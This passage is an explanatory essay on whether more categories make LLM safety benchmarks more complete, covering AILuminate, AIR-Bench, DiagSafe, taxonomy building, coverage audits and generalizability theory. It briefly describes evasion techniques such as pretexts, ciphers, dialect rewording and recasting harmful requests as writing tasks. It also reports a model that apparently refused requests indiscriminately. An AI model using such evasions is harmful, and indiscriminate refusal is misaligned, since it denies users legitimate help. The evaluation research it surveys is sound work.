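# Does adding more categories to a safety benchmark increase its coverage?

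## Safety benchmarks, their categories and three meanings of coverage

A safety benchmark is a standard set of test prompts, with rules for scoring the responses, that researchers use to compare how often language models produce harmful output. Companies that build models or put them into products use the results, as do bodies that write standards. Benchmarks sort their prompts into categories such as violent crime, self-harm or privacy, and benchmark papers tend to state the number of categories prominently. AILuminate, an industry benchmark from 2025, has 12. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents 94 "risk dimensions" and criticises earlier evaluations for covering too few. AIR-Bench 2024 has 314.

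How complete a safety benchmark is depends on both its list of categories and how that list is turned into a score. The number of categories describes only the list. A buyer who sees one model tested on 12 categories and another tested on 314 will probably assume that the second test was more complete, and may be right.

### From a list of risks to a score

A safety benchmark starts with a taxonomy, the full list of categories, often arranged in levels from broad to narrow. Developers base it on laws, company policies, earlier benchmarks or their own judgment. A category is a named group of test prompts for one kind of risk, and each prompt is called an item. Categories are called "hazards" in AILuminate, "dimensions" in ForesightSafety Bench and "labels" in DiagSafe, a benchmark from Tencent.

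AILuminate is a convenient example of the remaining steps because its makers documented them in detail. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes how the nonprofit MLCommons hired three suppliers to write prompts, spread evenly over the 12 hazards and two kinds of imagined user. One kind asks for harmful help outright, while the other knows a little about safeguards and offers a pretext, such as being a safety researcher. Each hazard has 1,000 prompts in an official set, kept secret so that developers cannot tune a model to it, and another 1,000 in a practice set for developers. Both sets are random draws from the same pool.

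The model under test then responds to each prompt once, with no follow-up, and a judge scores the response. The judge can be a person, a fixed rule or another model. AILuminate uses several language models that vote, in effect, on whether a response violates the written standard, and people check a small share of the verdicts. *AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses a single model, GPT-4o, with separate instructions for each category. GPT-4o gives 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for an ambiguous response and 0 for detailed harmful help. The benchmark's main score is the share of responses that earn a 1, so an ambiguous response counts the same as a harmful one.

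A category score is a model's result on the items in one category. The last step is to combine the results from all categories into one number, the composite score. In AILuminate, the composite is the percentage of all 12,000 responses that are violating. This equals the mean of the 12 hazard scores because every hazard has the same number of prompts. AILuminate then converts the percentage into a grade, mostly by comparing it with the result of a reference built from two of the safest small open models. A system gets a "Good" if its violation rate is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference's.

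Other benchmarks average differently. *SafetyFlow* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) used software agents to assemble SafetyFlowBench, a benchmark of 23,446 prompts. The benchmark's overall score is the mean of the harmful rates for seven broad dimensions. Toxicity has 7,552 prompts and the dimension for child safety and sexual content has 1,069, so one bad response in the smaller dimension moves the overall score about seven times as far as one in the larger. The safety index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) pools at a higher level, combining five whole evaluations into one score.

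The category is assigned to the prompt, whatever the response contains. Ghosh and colleagues point out that a defamation prompt may draw a response that defames nobody but helps with a nonviolent crime. AILuminate's judges check for violations of any kind, so this response counts as unsafe and raises the model's percentage of violating responses in the defamation category.

### Counting categories and items

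The table below gives the number of categories and items in five benchmarks. The DiagSafe figures come from *Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), and the SORRY-Bench figures come from *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024). The last column gives the number of items per category, which is fixed by design in AILuminate and SORRY-Bench and is an average in the other three.

| Benchmark | Level of the taxonomy | Categories | Items | Average items per category |
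|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate v1.0 (2025), official set | hazards | 12 | 12,000 | 1,000 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 (earlier work) | level 3 | 45 | 5,694 | 127 |
| | level 4, the narrowest | 314 | 5,694 | 18 |
| SORRY-Bench (2024, earlier work), base set | categories | 44 | 440 | 10 |
| SafetyFlowBench (2025) | dimensions | 7 | 23,446 | 3,349 |
| | categories | 51 | 23,446 | 460 |
| | subcategories | 265 | 23,446 | 88 |
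| DiagSafe (2026) | first level | 11 | 3,489 | 317 |
| | second level | 34 | 3,489 | 103 |
| | third level | 84 | 3,489 | 42 |

The benchmark with the most categories has fewer than half as many items as the benchmark with 12. More importantly, the number of categories depends on which level of the taxonomy is counted. AIR-Bench has 4 categories at its top level and 16, 45 and 314 at successive levels below, all covering the same 5,694 prompts. DiagSafe can likewise be described as having 11 categories or 84, and quoting the larger number does not change the testing.

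Item counts also need care because many items are rewordings of others. Zeng and colleagues began with 1,873 base prompts, about six per narrow category, and expanded them to 5,694 by rephrasing them in uncommon dialects or attributing the requests to an authority. SORRY-Bench has ten base prompts per category, 440 in total, and Xie and colleagues add 8,800 more by applying 20 transformations to each, such as slang, misspellings, ciphers and translation. These variants test whether a model still refuses when the wording changes, but they don't add new harmful requests.

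### Three things that coverage can mean

People who say that a benchmark "covers" a lot may mean any of three quantities, and distinguishing between them is a large part of answering whether more categories help.

Nominal coverage is the number of categories a benchmark lists. It's the easiest kind of coverage to report, and authors use it to compare benchmarks. Zeng and colleagues checked three other benchmarks against the 45 third-level categories of their own taxonomy and found that SALAD-Bench addressed 32 of them (71%), HEx-PHI 23 and HarmBench 12. Those figures are useful for finding omissions, but a category with two prompts counts as much as one with two hundred.

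Content coverage is the share of the relevant behaviour that the items sample, weighted by how likely or how severe each kind of behaviour is. It is hard to measure because nobody has a complete inventory of the harmful things a model might do, and the weights are open to dispute. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) report that in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, about 5.9% of queries involve sexual content and about 0.05% involve self-harm, a ratio of more than 100 to 1. AILuminate gives each topic 1,000 prompts. That is far too many for self-harm relative to sexual content if only likelihood counts, but weighting by severity would justify a larger share for self-harm, perhaps much larger. Few benchmarks supply such a weight. Of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 36 distinguish levels of severity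 at all, and 81% test only risks that their designers had defined beforehand.

Behaviour also varies with factors that a list of topics leaves out. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate under ordinary use, but every model tested did worse when the prompts included deliberate attempts to break its safeguards. DiagSafe rewrote plainly worded harmful requests as elaborate writing or planning tasks with the same harmful aim, and unsafe responses became between 1.9 and 8.4 times as frequent, depending on the model. A benchmark with only the plain versions could have listed all 84 labels and still have missed most of those failures. Conversation length is another factor. MLCommons left bias out of AILuminate v1.0 because it counts bias among the hazards that need a longer context or repeated interactions to show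 up.

Empirical breadth is the number of independent ways in which the tested models are found to differ on the benchmark. If every model that is lax about fraud is equally lax about weapons and harassment, the three category scores give only one piece of information about how the models differ. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 models and found that three factors explain most of the variation between models: strictness of refusal, truthfulness and contextual harm. Three is few compared with 94 or 314, but these factors describe the pooled benchmarks, not the categories within any one of them.

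Low empirical breadth is not necessarily a fault. When Xie and colleagues tested more than 50 models, all but a handful refused most requests related to harassment. Such a category barely distinguishes between models, but it is still useful to know that nearly all of them pass.

An invented benchmark shows how the three quantities can differ. Suppose that harmful requests to a chatbot are of four kinds: phishing emails (40% of such requests), fake invoices (30%), self-harm (20%) and threats (10%). The benchmark has two categories, Fraud and Self-harm. Fraud contains 20 prompts, all about phishing, and Self-harm contains 20 about self-harm. For simplicity, a kind of request counts as sampled if the benchmark has prompts for it, so content coverage is 40% plus 20%, or 60%. Across ten models, failure rates in the two categories rise and fall together, so the empirical breadth is one.

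| Change to the starting benchmark | Nominal coverage | Content coverage | Empirical breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 60% | 1 |
| Split each category in two, with the same 40 prompts | 4 | 60% | 1 |
| Add 20 fake-invoice prompts to Fraud | 2 | 90% | 1 |
| Test five more models, with the same 40 prompts | 2 | 60% | 2 |

In the second row, the designers have only relabelled prompts, and each model fails equally often in both halves of a category. In the third row, the benchmark covers a kind of request it had missed, but the models that write phishing emails write fake invoices just as readily. In the last row, the benchmark stays the same, but the five new models come from a developer that trained hard against self-harm and neglected fraud, so how often a model fails on fraud prompts no longer predicts how often it fails on self-harm prompts. Empirical breadth therefore depends on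 both the benchmark and the group of models tested, and the same prompts may show more or less of it as new models come out.

Real benchmarks rarely change this cleanly, but AILuminate is close to the third row. Version 1.0 had 24,000 English prompts across two sets. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports 59,624 prompts in the later family of AILuminate tests, which are in English, French and Chinese and include tests of deliberate attack. There are still 12 hazard categories.

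### Reliability and validity

Two further terms come from psychological and educational testing. Reliability concerns whether a score would repeat under equivalent conditions, such as with other prompts of the same kind, another run of the same model, or another equally competent judge. For example, AILuminate's two prompt sets are random draws from one pool, so a model should get nearly the same score on each unless its developer has tuned it on the practice set. Ghosh and colleagues name the choice of prompts, errors by the judge, and randomness in the model's responses as the three main sources of uncertainty. They consider the judge the largest source at present, and they warn that the resulting error band can span more than one grade.

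A composite score and a category score from the same test can differ greatly in reliability. Li and colleagues compared three models whose overall unsafe rates on DiagSafe were between 18.6% and 20.9%. In the category for radiological and nuclear risks, their rates ranged from 11.6% to 26.0%. The overall figure may have hidden an important difference, but the category contains only one third-level label, and if that label has the average 42 prompts, the gap comes to about six responses. The reliability of the category score depends on whether a fresh set of 42 prompts would put the models in the same order.

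Validity is whether a score measures what it is claimed to measure. A judge that marked every response containing the word "sorry" as safe would be perfectly consistent, but it would pass a model that apologised before explaining how to commit a crime. SORRY-Bench avoids this by counting a response that gives substantial help as a failure, even if it opens with a warning. A subtler problem appears in DiagSafe, whose judge rates usefulness separately from 0 to 3. GPT-OSS-120B had low unsafe rates in every broad category, but its usefulness was mostly below 1.5, and Li and colleagues suspect that it was refusing requests indiscriminately. A benchmark made up only of harmful prompts would have recorded that as safety. Artificial Analysis guards against this mistake by also measuring whether models answer harmless requests.

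The two ideas partly overlap. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), which separates the risks a benchmark covers from the way it measures them, draws on the psychologist Samuel Messick's account of validity. Messick treated representative content as one aspect of validity and generalizability, which is close to reliability, as another. On that account, a safety score's validity depends partly on content coverage. Nominal coverage matters only if the longer list of categories also adds something else, such as prompts for behaviour that nobody had sampled before.

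Adding categories to a benchmark often adds new prompts, but sometimes it adds only new labels. If the total number of prompts is fixed, it can also leave fewer prompts in each category, which makes each category's score less reliable. When a benchmark gains categories, which improves: its content coverage, its empirical breadth, the reliability of its scores, or their validity?

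## How taxonomies are built, and what they leave out

Whether a new category adds new prompts or just a new label depends largely on how the benchmark's designers build their taxonomy. Designers have used four main methods: reading laws and company policies, seeking consensus in a committee, giving the work to language models, and combining published lists. With all four, the number of categories depends heavily on choices that have little to do with how many ways a model can misbehave.

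### Four ways to draw up a list

The 314 categories of AIR-Bench come from the AIR 2024 taxonomy, described in *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024). The taxonomy's compilers read eight government policies from the EU, the US and China and 16 policies from nine AI companies, line by line and without help from language models, and noted every specific risk they named. They then merged different wordings of the same risk and grouped the results into broader levels. The number of categories therefore depends on how specific the policies were. For example, OpenAI's policy restricted legal, medical and financial advice, while Google's policy for its Gemma models also mentioned accounting and government services, which added two categories.

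Many more of the categories come from pairing one list with another. For discrimination, the compilers paired every discriminatory activity with each of 20 protected characteristics, such as race, age and occupation, and got 60 categories. For privacy, they paired kinds of violation with types of sensitive data and got 72. Together these pairs make up 132 of the 314 categories, or 42%. Getting 60 categories from 20 characteristics implies three activities, so a twenty-first characteristic would add three more categories. The pairing is meant to make evaluators think about health data and location data separately, but the compilers acknowledge that companies don't usually try to address all 72 privacy risks one by one.

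A list of this kind contains only risks that somebody has already written a rule about, and the choice of documents narrows it further. The compilers excluded responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies explain how a model's dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, affect their decision to release it. They included Chinese regulations, which contributed categories such as "subverting state power". They also say that forcing companies to avoid some of these topics amounts to censorship. Someone who agrees would give those categories no weight in content coverage, however many prompts they contain.

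According to Ghosh and colleagues, an open working group, mostly researchers and engineers, chose AILuminate's hazards by consensus. The taxonomy had to be simple enough for companies, academics and regulators to adopt, so the group kept it to 12 categories by making them broad. It labelled two of these, sexual content and specialised advice, "contextual", meaning that a company may leave out either or both if they pose no hazard in its product, so the standard can yield 10, 11 or 12 categories.

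Zhu and colleagues tried to automate taxonomy building for SafetyFlowBench. They first asked language models to list every possible risk dimension and then divide each one. The lists changed from one run to the next and missed important topics, so the researchers instead had a software agent merge the taxonomies of SALAD-Bench, AIR-Bench and Do-Not-Answer. The resulting 265 subcategories are mostly inherited from these three benchmarks, which weren't independent, since SALAD-Bench had already taken prompts from Do-Not-Answer. Language models then sorted a pool of two million prompts into the merged taxonomy and wrote extra prompts for the categories that had few.

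SafetyFlow did not get its categories from clustering, though it is sometimes taken for an example of it. A clustering algorithm groups similar texts without a list to follow, so it could in principle find categories that nobody had planned. Yu and colleagues recommend clustering for models' outputs, and cite a case in which prompts all labeled "violent wrongdoing" separated into requests for operational plans and requests for role-play. But clustering would not settle how many categories there are. Ghosh and colleagues divided AILuminate's prompts into 13 groups with k-means, a common clustering algorithm that needs the number of clusters as an input. When GPT-4 named the groups, it called two of them "violent crimes" and two "intellectual property".

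Taxonomies compiled from other people's lists have the most categories. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), the first version of the database, from August 2024, had about 770 risk categories from 43 published frameworks. Updates added about 300 categories in December 2024, 600 in April 2025 and 200 in December 2025, and the database now has more than 1,700. The last two updates each drew on nine new frameworks, which supplied an average of about 67 categories each in April and 22 in December. The total's growth thus reflects how finely each framework divides its subject.

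The repository sorts its 1,700 entries into 7 domains and 24 subdomains. A subdomain has about 70 entries on average, many of them presumably different authors' versions of the same risk. This repetition is useful in a database meant to help people compare frameworks. However, the repository contains no test prompts, and a benchmark designer who copied every entry as a heading would still need to find out how many distinct behaviours the entries describe.

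### Splitting, overlapping and adding

Designers can raise a benchmark's category count by splitting a category into parts, creating one that overlaps existing categories, or adding one for behaviour that the benchmark did not test before. The first two can increase the count without testing any new behaviour.

MLCommons could double the number of categories in AILuminate from 12 to 24, without writing a new prompt, by splitting three of them into the parts they already cover. The definition of nonviolent crimes lists six kinds: personal, financial, property, drug, weapons and cyber crimes. Specialised advice covers four subjects (elections, finance, health and law), and indiscriminate weapons covers five types (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and high-yield explosive). Reporting these parts separately would replace three categories with 15.

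Overlap is harder to spot because the new category has its own name. SafetyFlowBench has one defamation category under human rights and another under malicious use. Zhu and colleagues explain that the first usually concerns individuals and the second companies, but a model that will write a false accusation against a shopkeeper will probably also write one against the shop. AIR 2024 divides harassment into 11 narrow categories, including bullying, shaming, humiliation, insults and trolling. No single company's policy mentions more than six of them. The list is longer because it combines the vocabularies of many policies, and it would be difficult to write a prompt about humiliation that had nothing to do with shaming or insults.

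The same taxonomy also includes a category that clearly adds coverage. None of the company policies mentioned disempowering workers, for example through undue surveillance, but a White House executive order of October 2023 did. A benchmark based only on company policies would have had no category for this risk, and probably no prompts about it.

Splitting categories can still improve content coverage indirectly. Once a designer has divided privacy into narrower categories such as health data and location data, a category with no prompts is easy to notice, and somebody may write some for it. AIR-Bench has prompts for all its narrow categories, so its detailed taxonomy did lead to some testing that a broad heading might not have. But some combinations of categories aren't worth testing. *SoSBENCH* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which contains 3,000 prompts asking for harmful help in six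 scientific fields, deliberately leaves some combinations of field and risk category empty, because chemistry has little to do with fraud or privacy and prompts combining them would be contrived.

One way to classify a proposed category is to give its prompts to annotators who have only the old taxonomy. If they put nearly all the prompts in one existing category, the new category is a split. If they spread the prompts over several, it is an overlap. Prompts that fit no existing category are an addition. This check only covers what the prompts are about. Models might still respond differently to the two halves of a split category, which can be examined through correlations between category scores.

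Even a category of entirely new prompts may not reveal new kinds of failure, because a response can belong to a different hazard category from its prompt. Some defamation prompts, for example, draw help with a nonviolent crime. Ghosh and colleagues don't ask annotators which category a response violates, so AILuminate's scores show which prompts led to failures but not which hazards the failures involved. If MLCommons added 1,000 prompts about stalking, and most of the unacceptable responses gave away somebody's private address, the benchmark would have a thirteenth category, but most of the failures would be of a kind that the privacy prompts already test. To find out what the new prompts contributed, someone would have to label each unacceptable response with the hazards it contains and look for any that the older prompts hadn't revealed.

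### What audits found missing

Yu and colleagues looked for gaps across the whole field. They searched preprints and the proceedings of machine learning, language processing and AI ethics conferences for papers whose titles or abstracts combined the word "benchmark" with terms such as "safety", "fairness", "privacy" or "red teaming". They read the benchmarks in batches and recorded what each tested and how. After 160 benchmarks, further batches of 10 to 15 showed no new patterns, but they continued to 210 to be sure. A second author checked each entry.

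They sorted the benchmarks with a matrix that asks whether people are aware of a risk and whether they understand it:

| Type of risk | What the benchmarks do | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Test documented failures, mostly with fixed prompts | 170 |
| Known unknowns | Search for new forms of an expected failure, for example by varying attack prompts automatically | 33 |
| Unknown knowns | Test problems that other fields have documented but safety testing neglects, such as inputs unlike the training data | 5 |
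| Unknown unknowns | Explore openly for failures that nobody had predicted | 2 |

Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks (34%) include a statement of which risks they do not cover. Such a statement would often be more helpful than the number of categories to a user who wants to know how complete a test was. Another gap is in test format rather than topics, as 143 benchmarks (68%) rely on a single exchange with the model.

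Yu and colleagues rightly describe their counts as indicative. They stopped sampling once they had seen enough variety, which is sensible for cataloguing practices but doesn't produce a sample representative enough for percentages. The boundaries of the matrix also require judgment, since a failure is no longer an unknown unknown once a benchmark has found it. But the ratio is 170 to 2, so even allowing for sizeable errors, nearly all of these benchmarks test what their designers already had in mind, and adding more categories of the same type would not change that.

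A different kind of audit starts from a list that regulators have written. The Code of Practice for the EU's AI Act names 13 capabilities and 9 propensities (behavioural tendencies) that developers of the most powerful models should assess. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to match 194,955 questions from six widely known benchmarks to these 22 categories. The model could assign a question to several categories. Four of the benchmarks are general tests of knowledge or reasoning, and one of those, MMLU, supplies 59% of the questions. The other two test social bias and truthfulness. The table shows some of the results.

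| Category in the Code of Practice | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 |
| Processing multiple modalities, such as text and images | 9,502 |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
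| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |
| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 |
| Conflict or poor coordination with other AI systems | 0 |

The six benchmarks have fairly good nominal coverage, with at least one question in 17 of the 22 categories. But the three largest categories account for 93% of assignments, and some of the rest are nearly empty. Some categories also have thousands of questions that barely test the behaviour in the category's name. Prandi and colleagues point out that most of the 9,502 questions on multiple modalities contain only text, such as a description of a geometric diagram. MMLU's 88,648 questions on hallucination are mostly exam questions, which count because a wrong answer may be invented.

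The zeros come from six benchmarks, which include none of the collections of harmful requests discussed so far, such as AILuminate or AIR-Bench. The study therefore shows what developers' most familiar tests leave out, and other existing tests may cover some of it. The matching is also poorly checked for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, where accuracy matters most. Prandi and colleagues compared the model's labels with experts' labels on 597 questions and found strong agreement (0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). But a sample of that size would probably contain none of the 17 questions about these capabilities, so the comparison can't show whether the model overlooked others.

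McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, asked how a benchmark might mislead someone who relies on it to make a decision. Their scoring system, BenchRisk, lists 57 possible failures and 196 measures against them. Each failure has a severity between 0 and 1 and starts with a likelihood of 1, and a benchmark earns points for measures that reduce either. For example, developers may be able to run a benchmark as often as they like, a failure with a severity of 0.8. Restricting access cuts the likelihood by 70%, so the risk (severity times likelihood) falls from 0.8 to 0.24 and the benchmark earns 0.56 points. McGregor and colleagues add up the points in each of five areas and convert each total to a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 means that no known risk remains.

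Scores for comprehensiveness, one of the five areas, ranged from 8 to 59 across the 26 benchmarks, many of which test capabilities. The median was 43.5. AILuminate, with 12 hazard categories, scored 51, and AIR-Bench, with 314 categories, scored 43. The highest score, 59, went to both HellaSwag, a capability test of common sense, and RealToxicityPrompts, which tests only whether models continue a text in a toxic way.

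Comprehensiveness here means that a benchmark's prompts match its claimed scope, so a narrow benchmark can outscore a broad one. McGregor and colleagues say that any benchmark could score highly by limiting its stated scope to what its prompts cover. Sixteen of the 26 benchmarks did nothing about the risk of defining the task too broadly for reasonable coverage. On this view, adding a category can make a benchmark less comprehensive if it expands the claimed scope more than it expands what the prompts cover.

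The individual scores are rough because they depend on expert estimates of severity and on public documents. When five of the authors separately scored a bias benchmark, all five agreed on 117 of the 196 measures. Some of the authors had also helped create AILuminate. The eight-point difference between AILuminate and AIR-Bench is therefore weak evidence that one is better than the other, but the scores give reason to doubt that 314 categories guarantee more complete coverage than 12.

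### Maps of prompts

Every audit of this kind compares benchmarks with a list of risks or failures, so it will miss whatever the list omits. Some benchmark authors try to show coverage without a list by mapping their prompts. They use a language model to turn each prompt into an embedding, a long series of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. Then they use a method such as t-SNE to plot the prompts in two dimensions, usually with similar embeddings near one another.

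Jiang and colleagues made such a map with 300 prompts each from SoSBench and two older benchmarks, AdvBench and StrongReject. The SoSBench prompts spread over a much larger area, which the researchers interpret as broader coverage.

The map is reasonable evidence that SoSBench contains prompts unlike those in the other two, but much weaker evidence about content coverage. t-SNE mainly preserves which points are close neighbours, so the size of an area on the map has no fixed meaning. Wording can also spread prompts apart. Jiang and colleagues deliberately replaced the common names of hazardous substances with synonyms, trade names and chemical formulas, to test whether models recognise dangers that take expertise to spot. This is a good test of models, but two requests for the same dangerous help may appear in different places on the map because one contains a formula.

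A map also doesn't show how often people make a request, how much harm would follow, or how models respond. It includes only the prompts in the benchmarks, so if none of the three has a prompt about collusion between AI systems, the map has no gap to mark the missing topic.

Embeddings are more useful for finding repetition. Zhu and colleagues compared prompts across four safety benchmarks and found that around 30% in each were redundant, and 40% in AIR-Bench. Such figures depend on how similar two prompts must be to count as duplicates. When Zhu and colleagues built their own benchmark, their software agent usually set the similarity threshold at 0.9. This left too many near-copies, so they lowered it to 0.75.

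### Estimating what nobody has seen

The Good-Turing estimate, which dates from 1953, approximates the probability that the next observation will be of a type not yet in the sample. Statisticians call this probability the missing mass. The estimate is the share of observations whose type occurs exactly once in the sample, so people can calculate it without knowing what the missing types are. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) uses it for facts absent from a model's training data, but it works for anything that people can sort into types.

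Suppose a company takes a random sample of conversations with its chatbot, finds 200 harmful responses and sorts them by type. Some types occur dozens of times, and 30 types occur only once. Dividing 30 by 200 gives an estimated 15% of future failures that will be of types the company has not seen yet. If 1% of all conversations contain a failure, about 0.15% will contain one of an unseen type.

This works because any of the 200 failures could have been found last. If one of the 30 that are the only failures of their type had been last, it would have revealed a new type. The share of such failures therefore indicates how often, at this stage of sampling, another failure would reveal a new type.

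The 15% is a share of failures and doesn't directly measure the number of unseen types, which could be a few fairly common ones or thousands of rare ones. Ecologists use a related formula, Chao's lower bound, to estimate how many species a survey has missed. It squares the number of types that occur once and divides by twice the number that occur twice. If 30 types of failure occurred once and 15 occurred twice, the company should expect at least 900 / 30 = 30 unseen types.

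With 200 observations, the estimate may be far from the true value. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows that, for any true distribution, an estimate from N independent observations is within 1/N + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/N) of the missing mass (the unseen share) with a probability of at least 1 − γ. For 200 failures and 95% confidence (γ = 0.05), the margin is 36 percentage points, so the unseen share could be anywhere from 0 to 51%. For 20,000 failures, the margin is 3.6 points. The error will usually be smaller than this worst-case margin, but a company that wants a firm bound needs thousands of failures.

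The missing-mass estimate also needs a random sample from real use. It relies on common types having more chances to recur than rare ones, and a benchmark with quotas removes that difference. AILuminate has 1,000 prompts for every hazard, so no hazard occurs exactly once and the formula would give a missing mass of zero, even if MLCommons had forgotten half of the hazards that matter. The number of prompts in a hand-written category reflects a designer's decision, so it carries no information about what the designer left out.

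Samples of real conversations come closer to what the method needs, although Yu and colleagues warn that even WildChat, the public collection they used, has sampling biases. Real use also changes over time as people find new ways to misuse a model. Recent work adapts the method to testing before and during deployment. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a bound on the missing mass that stays valid even if testers check results as they arrive and decide when to stop. The ordinary approach requires them to fix the sample size in advance. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which covers machine learning systems in general, also counts situations that have occurred too rarely for a system's performance in them to be reliable.

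The estimate still depends on how finely people sort the failures. With narrower types, more would occur only once and the unseen share would rise. If the company merged the same 200 failures into broad types and only six types occurred once, the share would fall to 3%. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes a similar effect in another application, where a sorting method that counts paraphrases as different inflates the estimate. Splitting categories would thus make the same sample of failures look less complete, even though it makes a benchmark look more complete. Two companies could compare their figures only if they used the same types and the same judge of what counts as a failure.

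Finally, the missing mass measures how frequent unseen failures are, not how severe they are. A type that makes up one in 10,000 failures has a 98% chance of being absent from a sample of 200, and it would add almost nothing to the missing mass. If that type is working instructions for a biological weapon, random sampling is a poor way to look for it. Somebody has to think of it beforehand and write the prompts.

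## How generalizability theory separates the sources of variation in a score

Running a benchmark on several models produces a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each item. Suppose one model gives unsafe responses to 21% of the items and another to 25%. The second model may really be less safe, but the gap may also come from the particular items or categories the designers chose, the wording of the prompts, or the judge. To find out whether more categories would make the comparison more reliable, the designers need to estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from categories.

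Generalizability theory is a set of statistical methods for separating the sources of variation in a score. It comes from educational testing, where classical test theory had divided every score into a true score and a single error term. Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam split that error term into its sources in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972), and Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (2001) is a later book on the subject. The methods use analysis of variance to estimate how large each source of variation is, without hypothesis tests.

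### Objects, facets and universes

The object of measurement is what the scores are meant to tell apart, such as pupils in a school test or, here, models. A facet is a condition of measurement that could have been different. Brennan (1992), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, imagines an investigator who wants to measure how well people write. She could choose from many essay topics and many raters to mark the essays, so topic and rater are her two facets.

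The conditions that Smith would accept make up her universe. She might accept only college instructors with a PhD in English as raters, while another investigator might want high school teachers, and the two would be answering different questions. A person's universe score is their average score over all acceptable combinations of topic and rater. For a safety benchmark, the equivalent is a model's unsafe rate over every category, item and judge that the evaluator would accept. Nobody can observe this rate, so evaluators estimate it from a sample.

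Two facets are crossed if every condition of one occurs with every condition of the other, as when every rater marks every essay. A facet is nested in another if each of its conditions occurs with only one condition of the other. Items are usually nested in categories; a prompt about phishing, for example, appears only under fraud. Models are crossed with items if every model gets the same prompts.

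An analysis has two stages. In a G-study (generalizability study), researchers collect scores and estimate a variance component for each source. In a D-study (decision study), they use those components to predict how reliable a different design would be, without collecting new scores.

In a California science assessment, students carried out five practical tasks, such as identifying an unknown rock, and three raters marked each one. In *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory* (2003), Brennan gives a predicted dependability, a measure of reliability between 0 and 1, of 0.70 for five tasks with three raters and 0.80 for ten tasks with one rater, even though the second design needs only 10 ratings per student instead of 15. Extra tasks helped much more than extra raters because students differed greatly in which tasks they did well, whereas the raters almost always agreed.

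### The five components of a benchmark score

Consider a benchmark in which every model answers all the items, each item belongs to one category, and all categories have the same number of items. The notation for this design is p × (i:c), where p is the model (originally the person), i the item and c the category. The cross means "crossed with" and the colon "nested within". Each score is 1 if the response is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The variance of these single scores is the sum of five components:

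var(X) = var(p) + var(c) + var(i:c) + var(pc) + var(pi:c)

| Component | Source | When it is large |
|---|---|---|
| var(p) | Model | Some models are unsafe more often than others overall |
| var(c) | Category | Some categories draw more unsafe responses than others from models in general |
| var(i:c) | Item within category | Some prompts draw more unsafe responses than others in the same category |
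| var(pc) | Model-by-category interaction | Models rank differently from one category to another |
| var(pi:c) | Model-by-item interaction and residual | Models react differently to particular prompts, or responses and verdicts vary by chance |

Each item occurs in only one category, so analysts can't separate the item's general effect from its effect in that category, and var(i:c) contains both. The residual, var(pi:c), contains all the variation that the other components don't account for. If items could be crossed with categories, there would be seven components.

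The bar exam taken by law candidates has the same structure, with 200 right-or-wrong questions nested in six areas of law. *A Multivariate Generalizability Analysis of the Multistate Bar Examination* (Yin, 2004) analysed six sittings, each with about 19,000 to 46,000 candidates. Averaged over the sittings, the variance component for candidates was between 0.006 and 0.010 in each area. The candidate-by-question residual was between 0.17 and 0.20, about 20 to 30 times as large. A single answer therefore reveals very little about a candidate, which is why each area has more than 30 questions.

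How much each component matters depends on how people use the score. If they compare models that answered the same items, a category that trips up every model equally does no harm, because it raises all the scores together. Only the interactions with the model can distort the comparison. With n_c categories and n_i items in each, the relative error variance is:

relative error variance = var(pc)/n_c + var(pi:c)/(n_c n_i)

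If people read a score on its own, for example to check whether a model's unsafe rate is below 5%, it also matters whether the benchmark's categories and items happen to be hard or easy. The absolute error variance includes these effects:

absolute error variance = var(c)/n_c + var(i:c)/(n_c n_i) + relative error variance

Each kind of error has its own coefficient, which would equal 1 if there were no error:

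generalizability coefficient = var(p) / (var(p) + relative error variance)

dependability coefficient = var(p) / (var(p) + absolute error variance)

The number of items per category, n_i, divides var(pi:c) but not var(pc). Adding items to each category therefore reduces the noise from individual prompts, but not the error that arises because models rank differently in different categories. Only adding categories can reduce that error, and only if the new ones count as further draws from the universe.

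### A worked example

Suppose 20 models answer a benchmark with 10 categories of 100 items each. An analysis of variance gives mean squares of 4.32 for models, 0.32 for the model-by-category interaction and 0.12 for the residual.

The mean square for models, 4.32, is the variance of the 20 models' overall scores multiplied by the 1,000 items behind each score. The variance is therefore 4.32/1,000 = 0.00432, so the models' unsafe rates have a standard deviation of √0.00432 ≈ 0.066, or 6.6 percentage points.

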